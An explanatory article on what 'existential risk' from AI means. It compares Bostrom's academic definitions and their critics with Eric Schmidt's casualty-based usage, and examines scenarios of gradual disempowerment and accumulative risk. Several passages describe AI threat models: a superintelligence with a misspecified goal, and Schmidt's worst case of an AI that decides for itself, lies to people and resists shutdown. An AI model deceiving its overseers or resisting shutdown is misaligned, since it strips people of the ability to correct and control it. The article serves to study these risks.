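# Existential risk from AI: what the term means, how public figures use it, and what critics dispute

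## What "existential risk" means, and how it differs from catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future in some other way. Philosophers, many of them at Oxford, developed the concept of existential risk in the 2000s and 2010s to cover a range of dangers, including nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid strikes and, from the start, AI. Heads of AI companies, politicians and researchers have since brought the phrase into public debate.

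People use "existential risk" to mean different things. Some mean a disaster that kills very many people; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, defines it in terms of many people being harmed and killed. Others mean human extinction. In academic writing, the term also covers futures in which billions of people are alive, perhaps in comfort, but humanity has permanently lost most of what it could have become. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the first definition but not the second. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would qualify in the academic sense even if it killed nobody.

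A smaller confusion is between existential risk and existential catastrophe. The catastrophe is the event, and the risk is the chance that it happens. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes a biosecurity paper that gave certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of causing a chance of catastrophe.

### Bostrom's definition

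The academic sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that, if it happened, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded this as a risk that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a lasting and severe loss of its potential for "desirable future development".

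The word "premature" is there because every species ends eventually. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that physics guarantees this for humanity, and that if we lasted as long as physics allowed, we would have suffered no catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The word "desirable" is there because a civilization could expand enormously and still contain almost nothing worth having.

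Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which is broader than *Homo sapiens*. Under his definition, descendants who had evolved into another species would still count as humanity, and minds running on computers might too. Other writers mean only the human species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, defines human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The choice of definition hardly matters for an asteroid strike, but it can matter a great deal for AI, because whatever wiped out the human species might itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

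Whether something counts as a "risk" here also depends on what people know when they have to make a decision. Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts it because the people deciding at the time could not be sure. Someone can therefore hold that AI poses an existential risk while thinking disaster unlikely.

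Bostrom compares existential risks with ordinary ones on a grid of scope (how many people a bad event affects) and severity (how badly it affects each of them). His 2002 grid had six boxes, and he later enlarged it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reproduces a later version. Its scope axis runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational (numerous generations) to pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are those that are both pan-generational and crushing.

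*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes ageing on the grid, with a question mark. Ageing shows that a risk can kill everyone now alive without being existential, because new generations replace the dead.

Bostrom also excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either, though he adds that they would be terminal for the people and groups they destroyed. He excludes a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan too. From the point of view of humankind as a whole, he writes, even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Many readers will find that cold, but he has a practical reason for the separate category. Societies have learned to live with epidemics, accidents and wars by trial and error, which cannot work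 for an existential catastrophe because nobody gets a second try.

### The four classes

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he renamed them human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He also tied their definitions to "technological maturity", roughly the point at which a civilization has nearly all the productive power and control over nature it could ever have.

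Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches that point. In Bostrom's AI example, the makers of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task) give it the wrong goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware for the task, which kills the person who asked.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Most of Bostrom's examples don't involve AI, such as a collapsed civilization that has used up its easy coal and oil, or a world government that stops technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to suppress every revolt. AI could be a tool of such a government. Grey and Segerie list a stable totalitarian regime that no one can remove as an existential risk from AI, and this would count as permanent stagnation if the regime also stopped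 technological progress.

In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but the result is dismal and nobody can repair it. This can happen without anyone dying. For example, if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, the future might reflect only that group's peculiar values. How bad this would be depends on what those values are.

In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them. In Bostrom's 2002 version, evolutionary competition slowly wears away the things people value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might displace people from running society step by step, cites this passage and his later image of a "Disneyland with no children" as forerunners. The image describes a civilization that keeps growing after it has optimized away consciousness. But people could lose their influence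 to AI systems long before technological maturity, and the outcome would then be stagnation or a flawed realization instead.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls this last possibility permanent disempowerment and treats it as a separate outcome from extinction. Humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may go on living and even prosper. Under Bostrom's definition, whether this is an existential catastrophe would also depend on what the AI systems then did with the future. People who think self-government is valuable in itself could consider it one regardless.

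### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

Much of the case for treating existential catastrophe as a separate category goes back to a comparison by the British philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to pick the first, but he thought the second was very much greater.

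Parfit's claim that the step from the 99% war to the total war is the larger one depends on counting the people who would otherwise have lived. With a world population of about eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills 80 million more, so in deaths alone the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from there to extinction. But the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and most future lives could still happen, while the total war would prevent all of them. Bostrom agrees with Parfit and has estimated how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, over a million times the number of people now living. Bostrom regards this figure as conservative because it leaves out settlement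 of space.

The argument needs four separate assumptions. The survivors must recover, because if they never do, the 99% war was already an existential catastrophe, of the stagnation kind. The future must be long, and life in it must be good on balance. The most disputed assumption is that it is a loss when people who would have had good lives never come to exist. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser global one depends "very sensitively" on how much weight we give possible future people.

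Many philosophers give little or no weight to the loss of people who would otherwise have existed in the future. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists cannot lose anything. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, in a way that leaves them unable to have children, and that everyone chooses to do so. Human history ends when the last of them dies, but nobody has died early and everyone got what they chose. On a person-affecting view, nothing bad has happened. Someone who accepts this would still be horrified by a war that killed eight billion people, but only because of those deaths. They would consider a war that killed 99% of people nearly as bad as one that killed everyone, and would see no sharp break at extinction.

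Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to two philosophers who argue along these lines. Both assume that failing to exist cannot harm a merely possible person, so such a person has no claim on anyone to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek borrow Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be *good for* someone without being *better for* them, since there is no one for whom never existing would be worse. If that is right, possible people might have claims after all, and nothing in the opponents' own moral theories rules this out. The argument makes the person-affecting premise optional, but it falls well short of showing that 10<sup>16</sup> possible people outweigh the eight billion actual ones.

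Greaves adds that people have other reasons to doubt that extinction would be bad. Some give relieving suffering strong priority over creating happiness, and some think humans do so much harm to animals that our early extinction would be an improvement. She notes that even these people are likely to want a word for outcomes such as a permanent technological tyranny. They may care mostly about the part of Bostrom's definition that covers outcomes other than extinction.

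Parfit was right about what most people would answer. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested the comparison on British respondents, using 80% dead instead of 99%. In that version, the first step, to near-extinction, kills four times as many people as the second, to extinction, rather than 99 times as many. Still, of the 213 people who got the plain version and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the second step was the greater one. The share rose to 50% when the question reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when it described a very long future, better than today in every way. In an American sample, it rose from 19% with the plain version to 67% with the wonderful future. A survey cannot settle who is right about the ethics, but these results show that the argument depends heavily on its premise about the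 future, and that most people do not assume that premise unprompted.

Not everyone thinks human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next hundred years. In each sample, about two thirds or slightly more called it a bad outcome, and between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad.

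### Three candidate definitions

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) try to settle some cases that Bostrom's wording leaves open. They begin with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. This is clear and easy to understand, but they give an example where it picks out the wrong event. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and no one survives. By the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. Yet most of the damage happened when the regime took over, and after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone.

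Bostrom's definition handles this case correctly, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential. They then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime one day. If this takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes exactly the sort of event it was meant to warn about. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent and the label was wrong. They attribute the problem to Bostrom's wording, which treats potential as something humanity either has or has lost, when it comes in degrees.

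Their own proposal is that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. Greaves tightens this into an inequality. An event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value if humanity went extinct at once, painlessly),

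where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

As an invented example, suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0 and humanity's present prospects have a value of 100. The regime takes over and leaves people a 5% chance of escape. If they escape, humanity recovers fully, and if they don't, nothing of value remains. Expected value falls from 100 to 5, and this 95% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe even though escape is possible. If the chance of escape later disappears, the remaining 5 is lost too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that such a sequence contains two existential catastrophes. If people do escape, the value returns to 100, and they call this kind of event an existential "eucatastrophe".

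People can apply this definition without knowing the far future. But it allows existential catastrophes that happen twice or that humanity recovers from, which most people would find an odd use of the term. It also raises the question of whose probabilities count. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this and everyone else reasonably remains hopeful. If people later learned the truth, their estimate of the future would collapse. Someone reading the definition carelessly would then call the discovery the catastrophe, when it really happened at the takeover. Greaves recommends asking what an event causes rather than what it is evidence for. This matters for AI because people might lose control of their future some time before they found out.

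Ord returned to the language of potential in *The Precipice* (2020), where he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, which settles the hard case by definition but leaves unclear how remote the chance must be. The most useful part of the 2015 paper for ordinary purposes may be its advice to say "extinction risk" when you mean extinction, because everyone understands that term and "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis repeats the advice and observes that people often say "existential" when they are talking only about extinction.

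### Torres's objections

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) objects to three terms in Bostrom's definition. Torres argues that "potential" has no neutral meaning. A transhumanist (someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits) may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering, and no fact settles the dispute. "Intelligent life" is also unclear, because the term doesn't settle whether intelligent life would survive a volcanic winter that killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees. "Permanent" is too strong, because it would exclude a disaster that crippled civilization for a billion years before it recovered.

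The expected-value definition avoids the objection to "permanent", since a billion lost years can be a large loss whether or not recovery follows. The objection to "potential" still applies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" in their definition means whatever we care about.

Torres also uses two stories to test definitions of existential risk. In the first, *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into a wiser, kinder and cleverer species. Our species is then extinct, but nothing has gone wrong. This is a problem for anyone who defines existential risk as the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. In the second, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer, where it copies and improves itself until the copies are far cleverer than people. The copies kill every human being, then colonize space and live happily. Read literally, Bostrom's definition doesn't count this as an existential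 catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, on a transhumanist view, achieved its potential. Torres notes that Bostrom himself does treat such an event as an existential catastrophe, so the definition doesn't match what he means.

The disagreement here is about values, and a better-worded definition will not remove it. Greaves holds that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. Torres thinks the term should cover exactly this kind of case, where humanity is killed by its own creations. Torres tentatively suggests specifying that the catastrophe must befall our current population or any future population "that we care about". This gives the intended answer in both stories, but it moves the dispute from "potential" to "care about",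 because different people care about different successors.

A more technical complaint is that the 2008 version of the grid put personal, local, global and trans-generational on a single axis, although the first three describe how far an event reaches in space and the last describes how long it lasts. A mutation that one person passes on to descendants is both personal and trans-generational. Torres would therefore separate space from time and define an existential risk as global in space, trans-generational in time and terminal in severity. That seems a clear improvement, and Bostrom could accept it without giving up anything of substance.

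### Global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic, who edited the standard collection on the subject, use the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and they treat existential risks as an especially severe subset. They set no exact threshold, but they exclude a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, and include one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, even if some part of the world escapes. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. They count the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars among them.

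Other writers use different thresholds. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, which today would be some 800 million people. That is a much weaker condition than killing 10%. The 1918 influenza, which they give as an example, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. Their AI examples include mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies and cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system or infrastructure. Laws on AI also tend to define catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar amount of damage, with much lower thresholds.

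A catastrophe becomes existential when humanity cannot recover from it, not at any particular death toll. The death toll still matters, because a world that had lost most of its people might never rebuild. Bostrom suggests one reason it might not, which is that earlier generations have already used up the resources that were easiest to reach. How likely this is remains in dispute. Grey and Segerie cite work that puts the probability of a collapse without recovery extremely low. If that estimate is right, even an enormous death toll from AI would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe. Those who reject it have reason to worry that mass death would endanger humanity's future as well as harm the victims.

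The size of an AI disaster is also separate from its cause. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to design a biological weapon or write malware. The system may work exactly as its makers intended. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. This could happen suddenly, as with Bostrom's calculating superintelligence, or over years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual scenario in which AI displaces human workers until they cannot afford basic needs.

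Misuse and loss of control can each lead to a disaster of almost any size. If a small group used the first superintelligence to impose its values on the world permanently, that misuse could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. If an AI system copied itself beyond anyone's reach and kept committing petty fraud, people would have lost control of it, but the result would not be a catastrophe.

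## Eric Schmidt's definition: many people harmed or killed

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and later headed a US government commission on AI and national security. On 24 May 2023 he told the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London that his concern with AI was "actually existential". He said that "existential risk is defined as many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", as quoted in Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023).

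As examples, Schmidt said AI systems would "reasonably soon" be able to find zero-day exploits, which are ways of breaking into software through flaws its makers don't yet know about, or "discover new kinds of biology". According to Verdict, a technology news site, he called this "fiction today" but thought the reasoning was likely to hold. He wanted society to be ready to stop "evil people" from misusing such systems when that happened.

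Both examples are misuse, since the AI does what its user wants. Schmidt didn't explain how either would kill people, but attackers with enough zero-day exploits could shut down hospitals, power grids and water plants, and people would die without them. "New kinds of biology" presumably meant a new or altered pathogen. Most of the deaths implied by "many, many, many, many" would probably have to come from the biological example, because a pathogen spreads by itself after a single release, while a cyberattack would have to disable a great deal of infrastructure for a long time to kill as many people.

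Schmidt also compared AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is scarce, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that he told the summit "we are alive today because it was really hard to get that". He implied that AI has no ingredient as scarce. Anyone can copy a trained model once its files are public, although training a strong one takes many advanced chips. Schmidt offered no solution in London. Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) reports that he didn't expect the United States to create a new AI regulator and that he called the matter "a broader question for society".

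Schmidt did not have unemployment in mind as one of the dangers. He told the same audience that ageing countries would have too few workers for at least the next 30 years. In *Society's refusal to have enough babies is what will save it*, an article about those remarks, Bove (2023) also uses the term loosely, calling the falling birth rate "another existential risk afflicting society".

### From dismissal to "extreme risk"

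Seven years earlier, Schmidt had dismissed the idea that machines might threaten people. At Columbia University in March 2016, when he was chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, he said that fears of computers running amok came from the movies. He argued that AI could solve a problem only after people had done the hard work of defining it (Roberts, 2016, *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). That June he and the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun published an article headed "Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence", which is listed on Fortune's *Eric Schmidt* page. In February 2017 he said that questions about a robot uprising were important but "ones that we're not facing right now" (Fortune, 2017).

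Even in 2016, though, Schmidt acknowledged that Google's leaders worried about dictators using AI. His concern about misuse therefore long predates the London definition, and he held it while he still considered a machine takeover far-fetched.

By November 2023 Schmidt was taking loss of control seriously too. At a summit held by the news site Axios, he compared AI to the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It took 18 years after the bombings to get a treaty on nuclear testing, he said, and "we don't have that kind of time today". He thought AI could be powerful enough to harm humanity within five to ten years. Al-Sibai reports in *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years* that Schmidt's worst case was a computer that had begun to decide for itself what to do, perhaps with access to weapons, and perhaps while lying to people about it. Schmidt proposed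 an international body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to give policymakers accurate information.

In December 2024 Schmidt told ABC News that "when the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that somebody should, metaphorically, have a hand on the plug. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, adds that people would have to make sure the AI could not resist a shutdown.

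Two months later he returned to misuse. In a BBC interview during the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, he said that his real fears were about "extreme risk", and described an "Osama bin Laden scenario" in which "some truly evil person" takes over part of modern life and uses it to harm innocent people. AI News (2025) reports that he named North Korea, Iran and Russia as states that might misuse AI, and that biological attacks were among his concerns. He supported American limits on exports of advanced chips, which fits his remark about uranium, since chips are AI's closest equivalent to a scarce ingredient. He also warned governments against regulating too much. He had spoken of extreme risk before, at a forum held by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, where he predicted that the coming decade would bring "the possibility of extreme risk events".

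In March 2025 Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that the United States should not try to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) through a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project. It says rival states would respond if one country were building a decisive advantage, and Fortune (2025) describes the fear behind the paper as a race that could lead to conflict between superpowers. The paper proposes deterrence instead, in which a state that made a bid for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects. In this scenario, people could die in a war over AI before anyone had built a superintelligence.

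Schmidt has described dangers from terrorists, hostile governments, machines that make their own decisions, and war between great powers. A definition based on the number of victims covers all of these because it leaves out the cause, but it also obscures the differences between them. For example, checking who buys synthetic DNA would help against a terrorist with a pathogen but not against an AI system that resists shutdown.

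Schmidt set out his view of superintelligence most fully in March 2026, at a public debate in New York (transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*). Another speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Schmidt replied that this account "presumes some discoveries that have not occurred yet". He said that current systems predict the next word and that people set their objectives, much as he had said at Columbia ten years earlier. He agreed with Soares that there should be red lines. The one that interested him most was recursive self-improvement, the point at which a system begins to learn on its own. He said humanity would then have to decide what to allow.

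But he also said there was "plenty of evidence" that superintelligence "can be contained and it can be driven", and that eventually there would be "AI that controls AI". He described none of this evidence, and his comments on testing in the same debate make the claim harder to believe. He said that new abilities emerge in large models and "we don't know how to test" for them in advance, so companies release the models, find the problems and fix them. Bostrom considers this trial-and-error method useless against existential catastrophes. It works for a chatbot that gives offensive answers, but people might be unable to fix the problem if a superintelligence had escaped containment.

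Schmidt answered the charge that companies care only about profit by saying that "shareholder value is destroyed when all humans are dead". That is true, and it gives every company a reason to be careful. But a company that expects a rival to build the system anyway could still take the risk.

In July 2026 Schmidt signed a different sort of warning, an open letter from more than 200 economists and technology leaders organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks that include "large-scale job displacement". In March he had told the New York audience that every past prediction of mass job loss had been false. The letter mentions job displacement as a possibility, alongside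 large gains in living standards, so he hasn't flatly contradicted himself, but he does seem to take the possibility more seriously than he did in 2023.

In November 2026, after a US election that showed growing hostility to AI, Schmidt told Axios that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and talks about all the negatives. He had himself spent more than three years talking about mass death, though he usually mentioned the benefits too, and he didn't withdraw any of his warnings. In TechRadar's *"Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits"*, the journalist Eric Hal Schwartz argues in reply that millions of people have used these products and can appreciate them while still being unhappy about AI.

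### What his investments do and do not show

Schmidt has invested heavily in AI. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that he owns about 1% of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (*Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake*, The Straits Times, 2026). He put in tens of millions of dollars in 2021, when the company's valuation was $461 million. At its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 1% stake would be worth nearly $10 billion. Osmonbekov (2026) calculates in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that the stake would be worth as much as $20 billion at the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for when it went public. It is unclear whether he has sold any of the shares. He has also invested in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs.

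Schmidt has also been developing a defence company, White Stork, which has provided Ukraine with drones that use AI, according to Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful*. In the same week as his warning on ABC about unplugging AI, he told another broadcaster that the future of war was networked drones controlled by AI, with people keeping "meaningful" control over them. Gizmodo accuses him of promoting his own investments when he talks about AI's dangers.

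Schmidt's finances are a poor explanation of why he changed his mind, because he stood to gain from AI both times. In 2016 he was chairman of a company with one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and he said there was little to fear. In 2023 he held a stake in a different laboratory and said that very many people might die. The size of his stake is also not evidence of whether an AI system can help design a pathogen, which is a question for biologists and for tests of the systems.

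Schmidt's investments matter more when he asks people to take his word for something. In the New York debate he said that AI companies were "well aware of the dangers", and that he knew this because he worked with them. The host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, had opened the evening by disclosing that he was part of a lawsuit against Anthropic, but Schmidt did not mention his own stake in the company. A listener who knew about the stake would have good reason to want independent evidence that the companies have the dangers under control, or that they could contain a superintelligence. White Stork gives a milder reason for caution, because someone who sells weapons for use against Russia may naturally think of AI danger in terms of hostile states.

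### Two events that separate the definitions

Schmidt said existential risk "is defined as" many people harmed or killed, as though this were the standard meaning. His definition is broader than the academic one in some ways and narrower in others, as two hypothetical events show.

In Event A, an engineered pandemic kills 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, leaving 8.118 billion dead. The 82 million survivors keep enough knowledge and farmland to survive, and over centuries they rebuild a civilization as good as ours, with a long future ahead of it.

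In Event B, nobody dies. AI systems gradually come to run companies, governments and armies, and humans permanently lose control of the future. People live in reasonable comfort, but their votes and objections have no effect. The systems use the world's resources, and later those of other planets, for purposes that almost everyone alive today would consider worthless.

| Event | Deaths | Schmidt's wording | Bostrom's definition |
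|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic, survivors rebuild | 8.118 billion | existential | not existential |
| B: human control ends for good | none | not existential | existential |
| Human extinction | 8.2 billion | existential | existential |
| A year of road accidents | over 1 million | existential, if taken literally | not existential |

Bostrom's definition excludes Event A because humanity recovers, and includes Event B because humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have been. Without the last detail of Event B, the loss of control alone might not qualify.

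Road accidents are in the table because Schmidt gave no threshold. They kill over a million people a year and injure tens of millions, which is many people harmed or killed by any ordinary standard. He probably meant a single disaster far larger than anything in normal life, and obviously not road accidents, but he didn't say how large, and including people who are "harmed" makes the definition even broader.

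The word "harmed" could also make Schmidt's definition include Event B. If losing all say over the future is a harm, then B harms 8.2 billion people. Nothing in his two examples suggests that he was thinking of this, and under this reading, counting casualties would no longer be enough to apply the definition. People would first have to agree on whether someone who is comfortable, healthy and powerless has been harmed.

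For someone deciding beforehand what to prevent, the two definitions are closer than the table suggests. The survivors rebuild in Event A, but nobody could know this in advance. If they had a 90% chance of rebuilding, the pandemic would carry a 10% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which would give him a strong reason to prevent it in addition to the 8 billion deaths. So both men would want to stop Event A. The choice of definition matters in practice for Event B, because someone who looks only for mass casualties has no reason to prepare for it.

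### How control could end without anyone dying

Schmidt's usual remedy for dangerous AI is to have a person ready to unplug it, which works only if somebody sees the danger while they can still act. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how AI might displace people from running society, describes how Event B could happen without anyone getting that chance.

They begin by asking why large institutions serve human interests at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats these people badly enough may face strikes, a loss of tax revenue or an army that refuses to fire on a crowd. This dependence gives people some influence even where they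 have no vote.

Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one kind of work after another. A company that keeps its human staff will lose business to competitors that don't. As this spreads, wages make up a shrinking share of income, and most people have less to spend. Companies then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want and more reason to serve those with money, who may increasingly be other automated companies.

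A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' productivity, much like a state that lives on oil revenue. If AI systems also do the work of its police, soldiers and officials, it doesn't need its citizens' cooperation either. Elections may continue, but the government is under less pressure to respect the results.

The third area is culture. AI systems may come to produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. In the past, ideas could spread only if people adopted them and passed them on, which tended to weed out the most damaging ones. This check weakens when machines produce and pass on much of the culture.

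Each change makes the others harder to resist. Rich AI companies can influence laws and public opinion. A government that relies on their taxes is reluctant to restrain them, and people who have grown up with AI advisers and companions may see little reason to object. By the time most people want their influence back, they may be unable to regain it, and disconnecting the systems would also cut off their income and food supply. This can all happen without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying its user.

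Schmidt has raised other concerns about AI that his definition of existential risk excludes unless they end in mass casualties. In *Genesis*, he, Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie worry that people may start to worship the new intelligence and "develop it into a religion". Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports that he described AI systems as "the great addiction machines and the great persuaders", which a demagogue could use to promise everything to everyone.

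Schmidt would probably object to the first step, the loss of work. At the New York debate he said that the American economy is fairly good at recycling jobs, and that people who work with computers earn more than people who don't. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, had already given a reason this time might be different. She said earlier machines took over menial tasks and left people the creative and intellectual ones, which AI now threatens to take over. History supports Schmidt so far, but no past machine could do nearly every job, so history is weak evidence about what would happen if one could.

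Some people would keep their influence as owners even if nobody needed their labour. A household with shares in AI companies could live on dividends and still spend, donate and lobby. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't apply to people who own nothing. Shareholders also rely on courts and governments to enforce their ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to drift away from human control too.

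Another objection is that if each AI system does what its user wants, people can ask it whether they are losing power and what to do about it. But competition could keep them from acting on the answers. A company might learn from its own AI that automation will disempower everyone in the long run, and still automate, because it would go bankrupt if it stopped alone. Governments have solved similar problems by making rules for everyone, as they did with child labour. Whether they could do it again depends a good deal on timing, since people would have to demand the rules while governments still needed their citizens.

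Schmidt trusts this kind of correction. Asked in New York to describe the world in 2030, he bet that American democracy would survive and that legislation would deal with the technology's excesses. He also listed forces that already restrain AI companies, including US and European law, shareholders and consumers. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technology officer of the US Federal Trade Commission, was less confident. She said the commission was good at policing physical businesses but had no way of doing the same online. She also described how Facebook, after researchers showed that its advertising system discriminated in housing, introduced a fix that her students found worse than the original. The Facebook case shows that correction can be slow and incomplete even while institutions depend heavily on people, though Schmidt could reply that outsiders did at least find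 the problem.

The weakest part of *Gradual Disempowerment* is the claim that people's loss of power would be permanent. Serfs, slaves and colonial subjects had very little power, and many of their descendants gained a good deal of it. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that rulers needed those people's work, and that AI would remove this leverage. That is reasonable, but nobody has ever seen a society that doesn't need human labour. The paper makes a slow route to Event B plausible but gives little basis for saying how likely it is.

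### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In the decisive case, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, causes extinction or irreversible collapse. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, are each survivable but interact and weaken society over time. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

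Suppose a country can recover from any shock up to size 100. AI-generated propaganda destroys trust in its officials, so people ignore emergency instructions, and the limit falls to 70. The country then hands its power grid and food distribution to a few automated systems that nobody can operate by hand, and the limit falls to 40. Nobody has died so far. Then a cyberattack of size 50 hits, and the country does not survive a shock it could have recovered from at the start.

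Someone using Schmidt's definition would count the victims of the cyberattack but miss the propaganda and the dependence on automation, which caused most of the damage. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story of the totalitarian regime and the supervolcano, the visible disaster also comes long after the important loss.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative routes to catastrophe, but the route doesn't determine the outcome. An accumulative process could end in collapse and billions of deaths, or in a quiet loss of control like Event B. Schmidt's wording would cover only the first. A decisive route could also lead to Event B, if a small group used AI to seize power overnight without killing anyone. Gradual disempowerment is best understood as an accumulative route, though an unusual one because it needs no final shock.

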